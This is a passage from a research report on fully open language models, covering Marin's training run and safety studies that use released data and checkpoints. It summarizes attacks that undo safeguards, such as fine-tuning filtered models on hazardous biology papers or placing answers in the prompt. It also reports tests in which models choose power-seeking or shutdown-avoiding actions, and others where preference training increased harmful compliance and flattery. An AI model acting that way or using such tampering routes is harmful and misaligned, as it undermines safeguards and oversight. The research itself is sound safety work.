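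With so little time to spare, the team used the weeks before launch to look for hidden faults. In a tenth of the runs, one calculation made the size of the output layer's weights collapse about once every 10,000 steps. Another fault involved the use of Hyperball, a method that keeps the overall size of a set of weights constant during training, on the weights that represent input tokens. The largest gradient spike was about 6 times the typical value, but raising the learning rate for those weights by 20% increased it to 60 times, and raising it by 40% increased it to 700 times. The model had seemed healthy but was close to becoming unstable, so the team stopped using Hyperball for those weights.

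*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that the data came from 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens, most of them from a handful of laboratories. The Marin team removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates and another 13.7 billion in documents that shared any 13 consecutive words with a benchmark. It sorted the rest into 200 groups by topic and quality, then used just over 1,000 small training runs to decide how often to draw from each. Ai2 used a similar method for Dolma 3 but collected much more of the original data itself. Marin's recipe depends on other groups continuing to publish data and keep it online.

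Training began in mid-August and finished on 5 November, after 18 trillion tokens. The public schedule had given 1 December as the end date. By the usual formula, the run took:

6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Over 80 days, that averages 4.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each of the 768 processors; over 90 days, it would have been 4.2 × 10¹⁴. The GB200's theoretical peak is about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ in the usual 16-bit format, so Marin achieved roughly 19% of it, compared with about 30% for Ai2 on older chips. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently because the processors constantly have to send tokens to one another's experts. The run used about 1.5 million GPU-hours, which would cost $4 million at the October 2026 price for the H100, a less powerful chip, so the commercial value of the gift was probably higher.

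These are Marin's main runs, with computation from the same formula:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 12.75 trillion | 6.1 × 10²³ |
| Marin 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Largest Delphi model | 25 billion | 25 billion | 0.6 trillion | 9.0 × 10²² |
| First mixture-of-experts model | 129 billion | 16 billion | 1 trillion | 9.6 × 10²² |
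| Snowball | 67 billion | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Marin 535B | 535 billion | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The newest model has 17 times as many parameters as Marin 32B but took only twice the computation to train. Open Athena calls the run the largest "open and live" one in history. The word "live" is important because pretraining LLM360's K2-V2 took about twice as much computation as this run, and pretraining the larger Apertus model took about two and a half times as much.

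Marin again published a forecast before the launch, this time of the model's loss on Paloma, a collection of test texts, based on runs 300 times smaller. About two weeks into training, Hall wrote that the loss was matching predictions and that the system recovered from hardware failures without waking anyone up. But the forecast is a weaker test of the scaling law than Delphi's was. Open Athena described it as the minimum performance to expect because the team planned to keep improving the model during the run, and they did change the data mix partway through. If the final loss is lower than forecast, the reason could be those improvements, an overly cautious prediction, or both.

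Dial describes the result as a base for experiments with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The team chose a fairly conventional design partly so that existing research on those methods would still apply.

### How outsiders take part

Anyone can comment on a GitHub issue, open one to suggest an experiment, or discuss an idea on Marin's Discord server. The documentation shows newcomers how to train a tiny language model, then how to run a larger experiment with about a billion parameters. People with a new method can test it on small models and share the results through a programme called Speedrun, as Xu did with Muon.

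Marin has attracted advice more easily than sustained work. Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter model released in October 2026, 17 months after the project's first release, was the first to include substantial contributions from researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) credits Harshit Varma of the University of California, Berkeley, with improving the model's use of a computer terminal, and Donghyun Lee, also of Berkeley, with work on reinforcement learning and a coding version. It credits Marianna Nezhurina of the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany with teaching the model to correct its own mistakes.

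Post-training may suit outside contributors better than pretraining because they can start from a finished model and test an idea with much less compute. The team made more than 100 versions of Snowball and published a map of how those versions relate. The released version descends from 14 of them, many of which got worse on at least some tests.

Feuer puts Snowball 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weights models of similar size and about level with OpenAI's gpt-oss. Snowball's average rank in Marin's comparison was 8.13, against 8.93 for gpt-oss (lower is better), but the difference is far too small to be statistically significant. Snowball's base model beat Marin 32B on the tests used for that model's launch, with a tenth of the computation.

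Working in public has also produced more material than a newcomer can easily read. Marin's GitHub numbering, which covers both issues and pull requests, had passed 10,000 by October 2026. Open Athena now offers a tool called mumwelt that answers questions about the project's records.

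## Safety research that uses released data and checkpoints

Outside researchers can sometimes use released data and checkpoints to trace where a model's behaviour came from without training another model. They can search the training text for the source of an answer or compare checkpoints to find out when a behaviour appeared. They can also count how often something occurs in the data and test whether the model handles common things differently from rare ones. Most of this research uses EleutherAI's Pythia or Ai2's Olmo.

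### Searching the training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds the parts of an Olmo model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training.

Scanning all the training text for each phrase would take far too long, so the software builds a list in advance of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. To find the longest match that starts at a given word of the answer, it looks up where the answer, from that word onward, would fall in the list. The longest match is always at one of the two neighbouring entries, so each starting word needs only one lookup.

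Most matches are ordinary phrases that tell nobody anything. To pick out unusual ones, the software multiplies together how common each token is in the training data:

passage score = frequency of token 1 × frequency of token 2 × frequency of token 3 × …

Long passages and rare words produce low scores. The answers in Ai2's speed test averaged 458 tokens. For an answer of that length, the tool keeps the 23 lowest-scoring passages and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This took 4.46 seconds on average, on a machine with 40 terabytes of fast storage and no GPUs.

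In one example, an Olmo model solved a combinatorics problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. OLMoTrace found that one line of the model's solution, which calculated the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, appeared word for word in the post-training data. Someone with only the model's weights could not have found this match.

An OLMoTrace match does not prove that the model got the line from that document, because it could have learned the same calculation from thousands of others. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of an answer or as evidence that it is true. Ai2 went further in its publicity for Olmo 3, promising that people could trace the model's reasoning to the data and training decisions "that produced" it (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research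 for AI safety, presents OLMoTrace as a way to identify memorized text, which is easier to defend.

Exact matching also misses text that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tests this on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. Each new name breaks the match into short pieces that also occur in many unrelated programs. The search would miss a paraphrase of a dangerous document in the same way.

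### Tracing an ability to kinds of text

Influence functions do not depend on matching words. They estimate how training on one document would affect the model's answer to a particular question. The software calculates the loss gradient, one number per parameter, for the document and for the question, then compares the two. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

influence ≈ gradient for the document · gradient for the question

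The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. A positive total suggests that learning the document would also help with the question, and a negative one suggests it would make the question harder to answer.

*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) applied a refined version of this method to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to find which text supports social reasoning, the ability to work out what people feel and intend. A model would need that ability to manipulate people as well as to help them.

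Olmo 3's training corpus, Dolma 3, has 1.26 billion distinct documents. A team led from Georgia Tech, with help from EleutherAI, sorted most of them into 576 categories, each combining one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats, and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each category. The scores for single documents were too noisy to interpret, so the team averaged them within each category.

A Georgia Tech team examined which categories of training data mattered for four benchmarks. The categories were similar for science reasoning, science knowledge and social-science knowledge, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.86. The social reasoning test correlated with those three at only 0.06 to 0.22. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), it depended more on literature, customer support, question-and-answer threads and other writing about people dealing with each other.

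To test whether the influential text mattered, the researchers made the model unlearn it and compared the damage with that from unlearning random documents on the same topic. Unlearning the influential documents lowered social reasoning accuracy by a median of 1.6 percentage points more, a small but clear effect. For science reasoning, however, unlearning the random documents did slightly more damage, so the test did not support the method there. Matlin and colleagues later repeated the work on EleutherAI's Comma and another open-data model. Targeted unlearning again did selective damage, but the important categories changed with the training corpus.

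The map also shows how useful a typical document in a category is, not how much the whole category contributed. The researchers sampled most categories equally, even though the largest has more than 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest.

Anyone with a model's weights can calculate gradients for any document, but without the training corpus they would be guessing which documents the model was trained on. The method also takes a lot of compute. The study used about 37,000 GPU-hours, roughly what it takes to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens.

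### Predicting what a model will memorize

Models sometimes repeat private information from their training data, such as a name and address. Developers would like to know whether a model will do this before they pay for a full training run. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) uses Pythia to test whether they can predict it reliably enough from a smaller model or an early checkpoint of the same model.

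The researchers prompted each model with 32 tokens of a training passage and counted the passage as memorized only if the model reproduced the next 32 tokens exactly. LLM360 later used the same test on Amber. The researchers then measured how well each model's memorized passages predicted those of the finished 12-billion-parameter model. Precision is the share of the predictor's memorized passages that the 12-billion-parameter model had also memorized. Recall is the share of the 12-billion-parameter model's memorized passages that the predictor had also memorized.

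| Predictor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Finished 70-million-parameter model | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| Finished 1.4-billion-parameter model | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| Finished 6.9-billion-parameter model | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12-billion-parameter model, 16% through training | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 12-billion-parameter model, 45% through training | 91.3% | 64.1% |
| 12-billion-parameter model, 86% through training | 94.3% | 91.6% |

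Recall matters more here, because a missed passage means training an expensive model that leaks it. Suppose the large model will memorize 1,000 sensitive passages. The 1.4-billion-parameter model would reveal about 554 of them, leaving developers falsely reassured about the other 446. Testing the large model partway through training is not much better, since recall passes 90% only after most of the training budget is spent. An earlier draft reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code, which the researchers later corrected.

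Biderman and colleagues found in the original Pythia paper that a passage's position in the training data does not affect whether the model memorizes it. This suggested putting sensitive text first and checking early whether the model has memorized it, but the low recall of the early checkpoints makes this a poor safeguard, at least by the strict 32-token test.

That test may be part of the problem, because it counts a model that gets 31 of the 32 tokens right as having memorized nothing. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) tracks individual tokens through Pythia's checkpoints. A large part of the memorization happens before step 20,000 of 143,000, well before many passages pass the strict test. Measuring memorization this way makes much earlier prediction possible, so the 2023 result may be too pessimistic.

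With only the final weights, a researcher could show that a model recites a passage when given its opening, but not when the model memorized it. The checkpoint comparison also depends on knowing the order of the training data. The researchers limited it to passages that the earliest checkpoint had trained on, because otherwise they could not have distinguished passages the model had failed to memorize from those it had not yet seen.

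### Finding when a safeguard weakened

Ai2 released checkpoints of Olmo 2 from before and after preference training on pairs of answers. The interpretability company Goodfire used these checkpoints in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), which reports that the 7-billion-parameter model refused certain harmful requests before preference training but often complied with them afterwards.

The requests all included an instruction about format. One was for a message spreading false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words. Both checkpoints refused the same request when it had no word limit.

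Goodfire then looked for the training examples responsible. It recorded the model's internal activity while the model processed a harmful answer and a refusal to the same request, and subtracted one from the other. It did the same for the accepted and rejected answers in all 378,000 training pairs, and scored each pair by how closely the two differences pointed in the same direction:

score = cosine of the angle between (accepted − rejected) and (harmful answer − refusal)

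A score near 1 means the pair pushes the model towards the harmful behaviour, and a score near −1 means it pushes the model away from it. In the highest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused. Many of these pairs looked like labelling mistakes.

Goodfire tested its suspicions by repeating the preference stage from the earlier checkpoint. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels reduced it by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics performance. The dataset's answers came from twenty language models, and leaving out those from the four worst models reduced the behaviour by 84%. Once the method was set up, scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for an influence method and $500 for using another language model to judge every pair.

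With only the final weights, Goodfire could have found that Olmo 2 complies with these requests, but not that the model used to refuse them. It also could not have found the mislabelled pairs.

### Predicting side effects from preference data

The company next tried to find such problems before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) examined Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. If a feature is more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, training should strengthen it.

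The researchers then trained a model on the data and compared its behaviour with their predictions. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in what changed for features that occur across the whole dataset, and 58% for behaviours tied to one kind of prompt. The prompt-specific behaviours are harder to predict because a typical group of such prompts makes up about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs.

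Preference training again made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, including Llama models from Meta as well as Olmo. It also made them less likely to refuse harmless ones, so some of the change was an improvement. The narrower side effects were stranger:

- In answers about sensitive topics, the model added more links to sources of help, almost all of them invented.
- It flattered people who asked nonsensical questions about physics, although its overall level of flattery hardly changed.
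- It got better at recognizing which benchmark a question came from, which makes test results less trustworthy.
- It became keen to write a kind of fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* points out that nobody would have written a test for the last of these. Fixing the problems was harder than finding them. Adjusting the reward during training restored refusals in models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but of the four narrow behaviours, only invented links showed a statistically significant reduction. Goodfire sells a product based on this work, so it has a reason to emphasize the successes, though the paper reports the failures plainly. Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, told Ai2 (2026) that the team could tell which part of the pipeline caused an effect by changing one part and comparing the result with the official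 checkpoints.

Rosser and Lee had less success in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They used several methods to find the training examples responsible for various behaviours in a low-compute imitation of Olmo 3's fine-tuning. Removing those examples and retraining was often no more effective than removing examples at random, and sometimes less. The exception was refusal, which Goodfire had also managed to change. Refusals may be unusually easy to trace because each one depends on a clear choice between two kinds of answer. A general habit probably comes from small contributions by a great many examples, so removing the top few thousand leaves the rest in place.

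### Counting how often facts appear

Frequency studies test whether a model handles something differently because it is common in the training data. Using Pythia's checkpoints, Biderman and colleagues found that accuracy did not begin to correlate with how often the relevant terms appeared until after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training. The correlation emerged in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters and hardly at all in smaller ones.

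*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He et al., 2025) used counts from Dolma, Ai2's earlier corpus, to study errors in which a model accepts a statement but rejects an equivalent one. An Olmo 2 model agreed that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. Since the model accepted the first statement, it cannot simply lack the fact.

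The researchers took pairs of people and places from a public database and counted every mention of them in Dolma. A plain text search for 100 names took 20 hours, so they built an index that could do it in 20 minutes. They then asked the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 about pairs in which one name appeared at least 100,000 times and the other no more than 1,000 times. These are the shares of true facts it accepted:

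| Relationship | Common name first | Rare name first |
|---|---|---|
| Married to | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Sibling of | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| Twinned with (towns) | 17.6% | 11.0% |
| Shares a border with | 14.7% | 14.1% |

All the differences except the one for borders were statistically significant. When both names were common, the order made no significant difference. He and his colleagues suspect that well-known names usually come first in a sentence, so the model trained on more examples in that order. They did not check this by counting how often each order appears in the corpus, but anyone with the corpus could.

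Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 make the same kind of error, so a researcher could have discovered the asymmetry from weights alone. Linking it to frequency required a known corpus, and Yuan He told Ai2 that Olmo "uniquely enabled" the work for that reason. Olmo 2 trained on a different mix from the version of Dolma that the researchers indexed, but this probably matters little when one name is at least a hundred times as common as the other. A bigger weakness is that the test used only true statements, so the results may just show that the model is more likely to say yes when a sentence starts with a famous name.

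Ai2 describes work by Aravind Krishnan, Siva Reddy and Marius Mosbach on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. They used the first 7-billion-parameter Olmo and its training corpus, Dolma, which is needed to tell how often each fact appeared in training. They found that more frequent facts are harder to erase, and that whether unlearning seems to succeed depends on how it is measured. A developer who tests an unlearning method only on obscure facts could therefore be too confident that it will remove widely published dangerous knowledge.

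### Random rewards and hidden training data

A study from 2025 showed how easily researchers can misread an experiment when they do not know what a model trained on. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba with open weights but private training data. The researchers replaced the usual reward for correct answers with worse and worse substitutes, including one that amounted to flipping a coin. The model started with a score of 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

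| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer from 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: half of all answers, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so Qwen could not have learned any from them. When the researchers trained Olmo 2 the same way, only correct rewards produced a significant improvement. Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse under the meaningless rewards. The difference had to come from something in Qwen's earlier training.

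Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math often works through problems by writing Python code, even though it cannot run the code. It did this in 65% of answers before training and in more than 90% after, even when the rewards were spurious. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Anything that made the model write code more often would therefore raise its score.

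In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues trace the encouragement to the training algorithm, which limits how far a token's probability can move in one update. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so the limit can stop it from falling but never from rising. A token with a probability of 0.02 hits the upper limit at 0.024. Random rewards should push each token up as often as down, but the limit biases the updates towards tokens that are already likely.

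Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that Qwen had already seen the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, and correctly answered 53.6% of these unfinished questions. It completed none of the questions in a newer problem set. When the researchers trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards reliably helped.

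Leaked questions very likely explain part of the gains. The original results also suggest this, since spurious rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points on a competition held after Qwen's training. But the arithmetic test used long sums, which are not much like competition problems, so it does not rule out the explanation based on code. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) connects the gains to particular layers in Qwen that seem to retrieve memorized answers.

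This argument has lasted so long partly because nobody outside Alibaba can search Qwen's training data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), a later paper on random rewards, has to rely on Alibaba's list to argue that its training problems had not leaked, since their sources do not appear there. Such a list is weak evidence because public datasets can contain whole test sets, as Ai2 discovered with Olmo 3.

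With Olmo, a researcher can search the training data for the test questions, or use the RL-Zero models that Ai2 built for such experiments. Shao and colleagues included Olmo 2 partly for this reason, but did not do the search themselves. Until someone does, Olmo's failure to improve shows that the effect depends on the model, but not which part of the training data makes the difference. Safety researchers face the same problem when they test whether reinforcement learning has made a model more honest or more deceptive, because they may be measuring a habit the model already had.

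### What small models leave out

Many of these studies use models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, and size clearly affects the results. The increase in harmful compliance was larger in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 2 than in the smaller one. Pythia's frequency effect appeared only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, which is slightly above the largest model in Ai2's newer Olmicro suite. The most worrying behaviours, such as deceiving a supervisor during a long task, may not show up at all in a base model from 2023, in which case researchers can't use its checkpoints to study when they emerge.

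The newest fully open models are far more capable than earlier ones, but searching their data and testing their checkpoints takes more computing resources. Some, such as LLM360's K2-Horizon, are also less complete releases.

### How often researchers choose fully open models

In 2023, Biderman and colleagues considered Pythia the only set of models suitable for their work on memorization. Researchers now have more models to choose from. Ai2 lists outside studies that relied on its releases, including work on unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and the reuse of human writing. In a testimonial for Ai2, a researcher named Seo calls Olmo the only sufficiently good model with published data and checkpoints, though LLM360 and the Swiss AI Initiative also release both.

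These examples come largely from people who make or use the models, and they do not show what share of safety papers use a fully open one. Open-weight models dominate at least one nearby field. Shao and colleagues describe Qwen as the default choice for research on reinforcement learning and cite ten studies whose conclusions rest mainly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Qwen is good at mathematics, and most researchers want a strong model more than a searchable corpus.

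Some researchers use released data to train models whose own pretraining data is private. Bhalla and colleagues ran most of their experiments by training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of this kind, on Ai2's public preference data. This works when the behaviour comes from the preference stage. However, filtering the preference pairs was not enough to suppress the fan fiction. Because Ai2 had also published the data from Olmo's previous training stage, the researchers could search it, and they found a much larger group of similar examples there.

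## Safety experiments that retrain from an open recipe

Searching a model's training data can suggest why it behaves a certain way, but the strongest test is to change the suspected cause and train the model again. Suppose a researcher thinks a model learned about dangerous viruses from certain scientific papers. With an open recipe, the researcher can remove those papers, keep the code, settings and remaining text the same, and train a second model. If the second model does much worse on questions about these viruses, the papers were the source.

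### Full retraining and branching

A full retraining starts from random weights. A branch starts from a checkpoint saved partway through an earlier run and changes only the training after that point. Pythia's developers branched when they swapped pronouns in the last 7% of the data. The cost of a branch is roughly:

cost of a branch = cost of a full run × share of the tokens still to come

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used both methods on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each full run covered 550 billion tokens and took about 20,000 H100 hours, which gives these approximate costs at the October 2026 rental price:

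| Starting point | Tokens still to train | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 550 billion | 20,000 | $55,000 |
| Checkpoint before midtraining | 50 billion | 1,800 | $5,000 |
| Finished base model | 1 billion | 36 | $100 |

The estimates for the branches are slightly low because late training uses longer texts, which cost more per token.

Branching from a checkpoint works well for testing something a developer could add late in training. It can't show what a model would be like if it had never read a particular text, because the checkpoint has already learned from it. Studies of missing knowledge therefore usually require retraining from scratch.

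Holding everything else fixed is difficult. If a researcher removes 9% of the text, the second model must train either on fewer tokens or on some of the remaining text twice. Results can also differ by chance between training runs, as they did with Pythia, and training four versions of a model three times each would cost about $660,000 at these prices. Tice and colleagues could afford only one run of each. They repeated every test with eight versions of the prompt, which measures the effect of wording but not the variation between training runs.

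### Removing hazardous biology before training

One of the largest of these experiments is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025), by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using Pythia's architecture. Most of the text came from DCLM, the open web dataset that Marin also used. The models differed only in how much weapons-related biology the researchers had removed from the data.

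The filter has two stages. Software first searches each document for about 6,000 specialist terms and approves any document that contains fewer than two of them. More than 90% of documents are approved this way. A small language model trained on labelled examples then classifies the rest as documents to keep or discard.

The researchers tried a strong and a weak version of the filter. The strong filter uses only the word list and discards every document it catches, about 8% of pretraining documents and 9% of those in the final 50-billion-token training stage. The weak filter treats the pretraining documents the same way, but in the final stage it uses the small model to keep harmless documents that the word list caught, so it removes only 5%.

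O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the classifier added 0.83% to the computation needed for training. But the whole filtering job took a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours, about 14% of the GPU time that Tice and colleagues report for one training run. Much of the filtering is word matching on CPUs, so the GPUs were probably idle for part of that time. A developer also has to filter a dataset only once, however many models it trains on that data.

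To measure hazardous knowledge, the team used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them.

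The filtered models scored close to chance on the first version and at chance on the second. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading showed little or no damage, although EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account for general readers, reports a slight drop in general knowledge with the strong filter. The team had expected discarding so much harmless text to do more damage, and came to think that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

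### How well the filter survives tampering

Anyone who downloads a model can train it on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues tested the effect of this by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the relevant papers over about 10,000 steps. The models learned some of the biology but still knew noticeably less than the unfiltered model.

Circuit breaking is a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up. Before tampering, it was about as effective as filtering, but it failed after a small amount of training on the papers, and even training on Wikipedia articles undid it. Other post-training safeguards typically fail within a few hundred steps of further training.

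Running 10,000 steps is still a weak barrier, since the attack took 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100. The researchers accept that someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. They think finding good text would be harder, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That might stop an individual with little training in biology, but a government or a well-funded group could pay experts to collect the papers. Nobody has measured how much expert-selected text an attacker would need.

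Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summaries, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one. A model that can search the web could find such text by itself.

Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the model's reasoning about the topic wherever the information comes from. Combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection. But an attacker who both trained the model on the papers and put the answer in the prompt defeated every combination the researchers tried. They also tried teaching the models false biology during the final stage, but this worked no better than filtering alone and sometimes raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

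CoreWeave donated the GPUs that O'Brien and colleagues used to develop the filter. The team ran the tampering tests on Isambard, an academic supercomputer in Bristol. They thank Prime Intellect, a computing company, for fixing hardware problems during pretraining.

EleutherAI explains that nobody had publicly tested such a simple idea because few academic groups could afford pretraining. Companies could afford it but had commercial and legal reasons to keep their methods private.

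### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

Deleting text works less well for changing how a model behaves. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. They started from Hugging Face's open recipe for its small model SmolLM2 and changed the data one step at a time. One such run of 600 billion tokens would take about 5,700 GPU-hours and cost around $16,000, by the usual formula for training compute and at the speed Ai2 achieved on H100s.

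They gave every model the same safety training afterwards, and nearly all of them then refused harmful requests. The differences appeared when the researchers trained the models a little further on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety. These are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded after that step:

| Pretraining text | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
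| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten with explanations of the risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus educational articles about why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| Full method, with warning markers and a safer way of choosing words | 8.4% |

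For the full method, the researchers scattered a special marker through harmful documents. When the finished model writes an answer, the software drafts several continuations and checks how likely the model is to produce the marker after each one. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker and continues from the best of the rest. Someone who downloads the model can turn this filtering off, so the 20.0% in the previous row is probably a better guide to the safety of an open model.

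In the second row, removing the harmful text made the model less safe, which seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues think the results differ because the studies tried to remove different things. Specific scientific facts appear in few documents, and a model can't easily work them out from the rest. A tendency to be rude or to go along with harmful requests needs no special knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost any text. A model may also need some examples of harm to recognize and refuse it.

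This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested it directly by filtering facts and tendencies from the same corpus. Maini and colleagues also changed the amount of synthetic text at each step, so part of the improvement could come from that text's quality or quantity rather than its moral content.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues studied whether language models misbehave partly because they are trained on so much text about AI misbehaving. The web contains many stories about rogue computers, as well as technical papers about deceptive models. A model told that it is an AI assistant might draw on this text to predict what an AI would do.

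The researchers, half of them at the Cambridge-based group Geodesic Research, compared four models. For the unfiltered baseline, they reused a pretrained checkpoint from *Deep Ignorance*, which saved about 18,000 GPU-hours. Kyle O'Brien, who had led that project's pretraining, also worked on this one. The researchers removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the text, from the second model's data. They added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, to the data for the other two. These documents showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations, and were generated with several models, including Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

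The tests described a situation and offered two actions, one of which served a goal such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The researchers had based the synthetic documents on one set of questions, drawn from articles, and kept another set, drawn from textbooks, separate. These are the rates at which each base model chose the worse action:

| Change to the training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
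|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and that effect carried over to the textbook questions. But the baseline model picked the worse action 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random choice. This may mostly mean that a small base model has no consistent preference and that the added documents gave it one. The baseline result does not show that ordinary web text makes models seek power.

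Tice and colleagues then trained all four models with Ai2's public post-training data for Olmo 3. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the worse action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. The model that had read about badly behaved AI was also safer than the baseline. It may have learned enough about bad behaviour for post-training to target that behaviour more easily.

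The branches, which took less compute, worked almost as well as full retraining. One model received the good examples only at the end, in an extra billion tokens, half of them synthetic. After post-training, it chose the worse action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such examples throughout. The good examples lowered average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, though some of that could be chance because there was only one run per version.

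Tice and colleagues say software and data from EleutherAI, Ai2, Hugging Face and the AI company Zyphra saved them from building a training system or collecting web pages themselves. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing gave them time on Isambard, and they also thank Lindley Lentati and Cambridge Inference for supporting their computing.

### When to intervene and whether the effect lasts

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) repeated the *Safety Pretraining* experiment but varied when the safety interventions began. The researchers added the rewritten documents and refusals from the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until that point, their 1.7-billion-parameter models trained only on safe web text.

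The best time to introduce the extra material depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary generation, models were usually safest when they first saw the material after 20% or 60% of training, and least safe when they never saw it. With the method that avoids the warning marker, introducing the material immediately was best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the marker meant.

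Starting earlier also meant using more safety text in total, so the experiment changed both the timing and the amount of safety text. Sam and colleagues point out that more text did not consistently produce a safer model, which suggests that timing matters too. But the error bars on the ordinary safety tests come from sampling each model's answers five times, so they don't show whether the same starting time would do best if pretraining were repeated.

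A bigger challenge came in March 2026 from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which describes an attempt to repeat Tice and colleagues' work using a private model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini reasoning model. The first author, Tomek Korbak, had also worked on *Deep Ignorance*. The team used Tice and colleagues' published documents to train one copy of the model on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI and another on the same amount about badly behaved AI. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had the same reasoning training, but no safety training, which might have hidden a difference between them.

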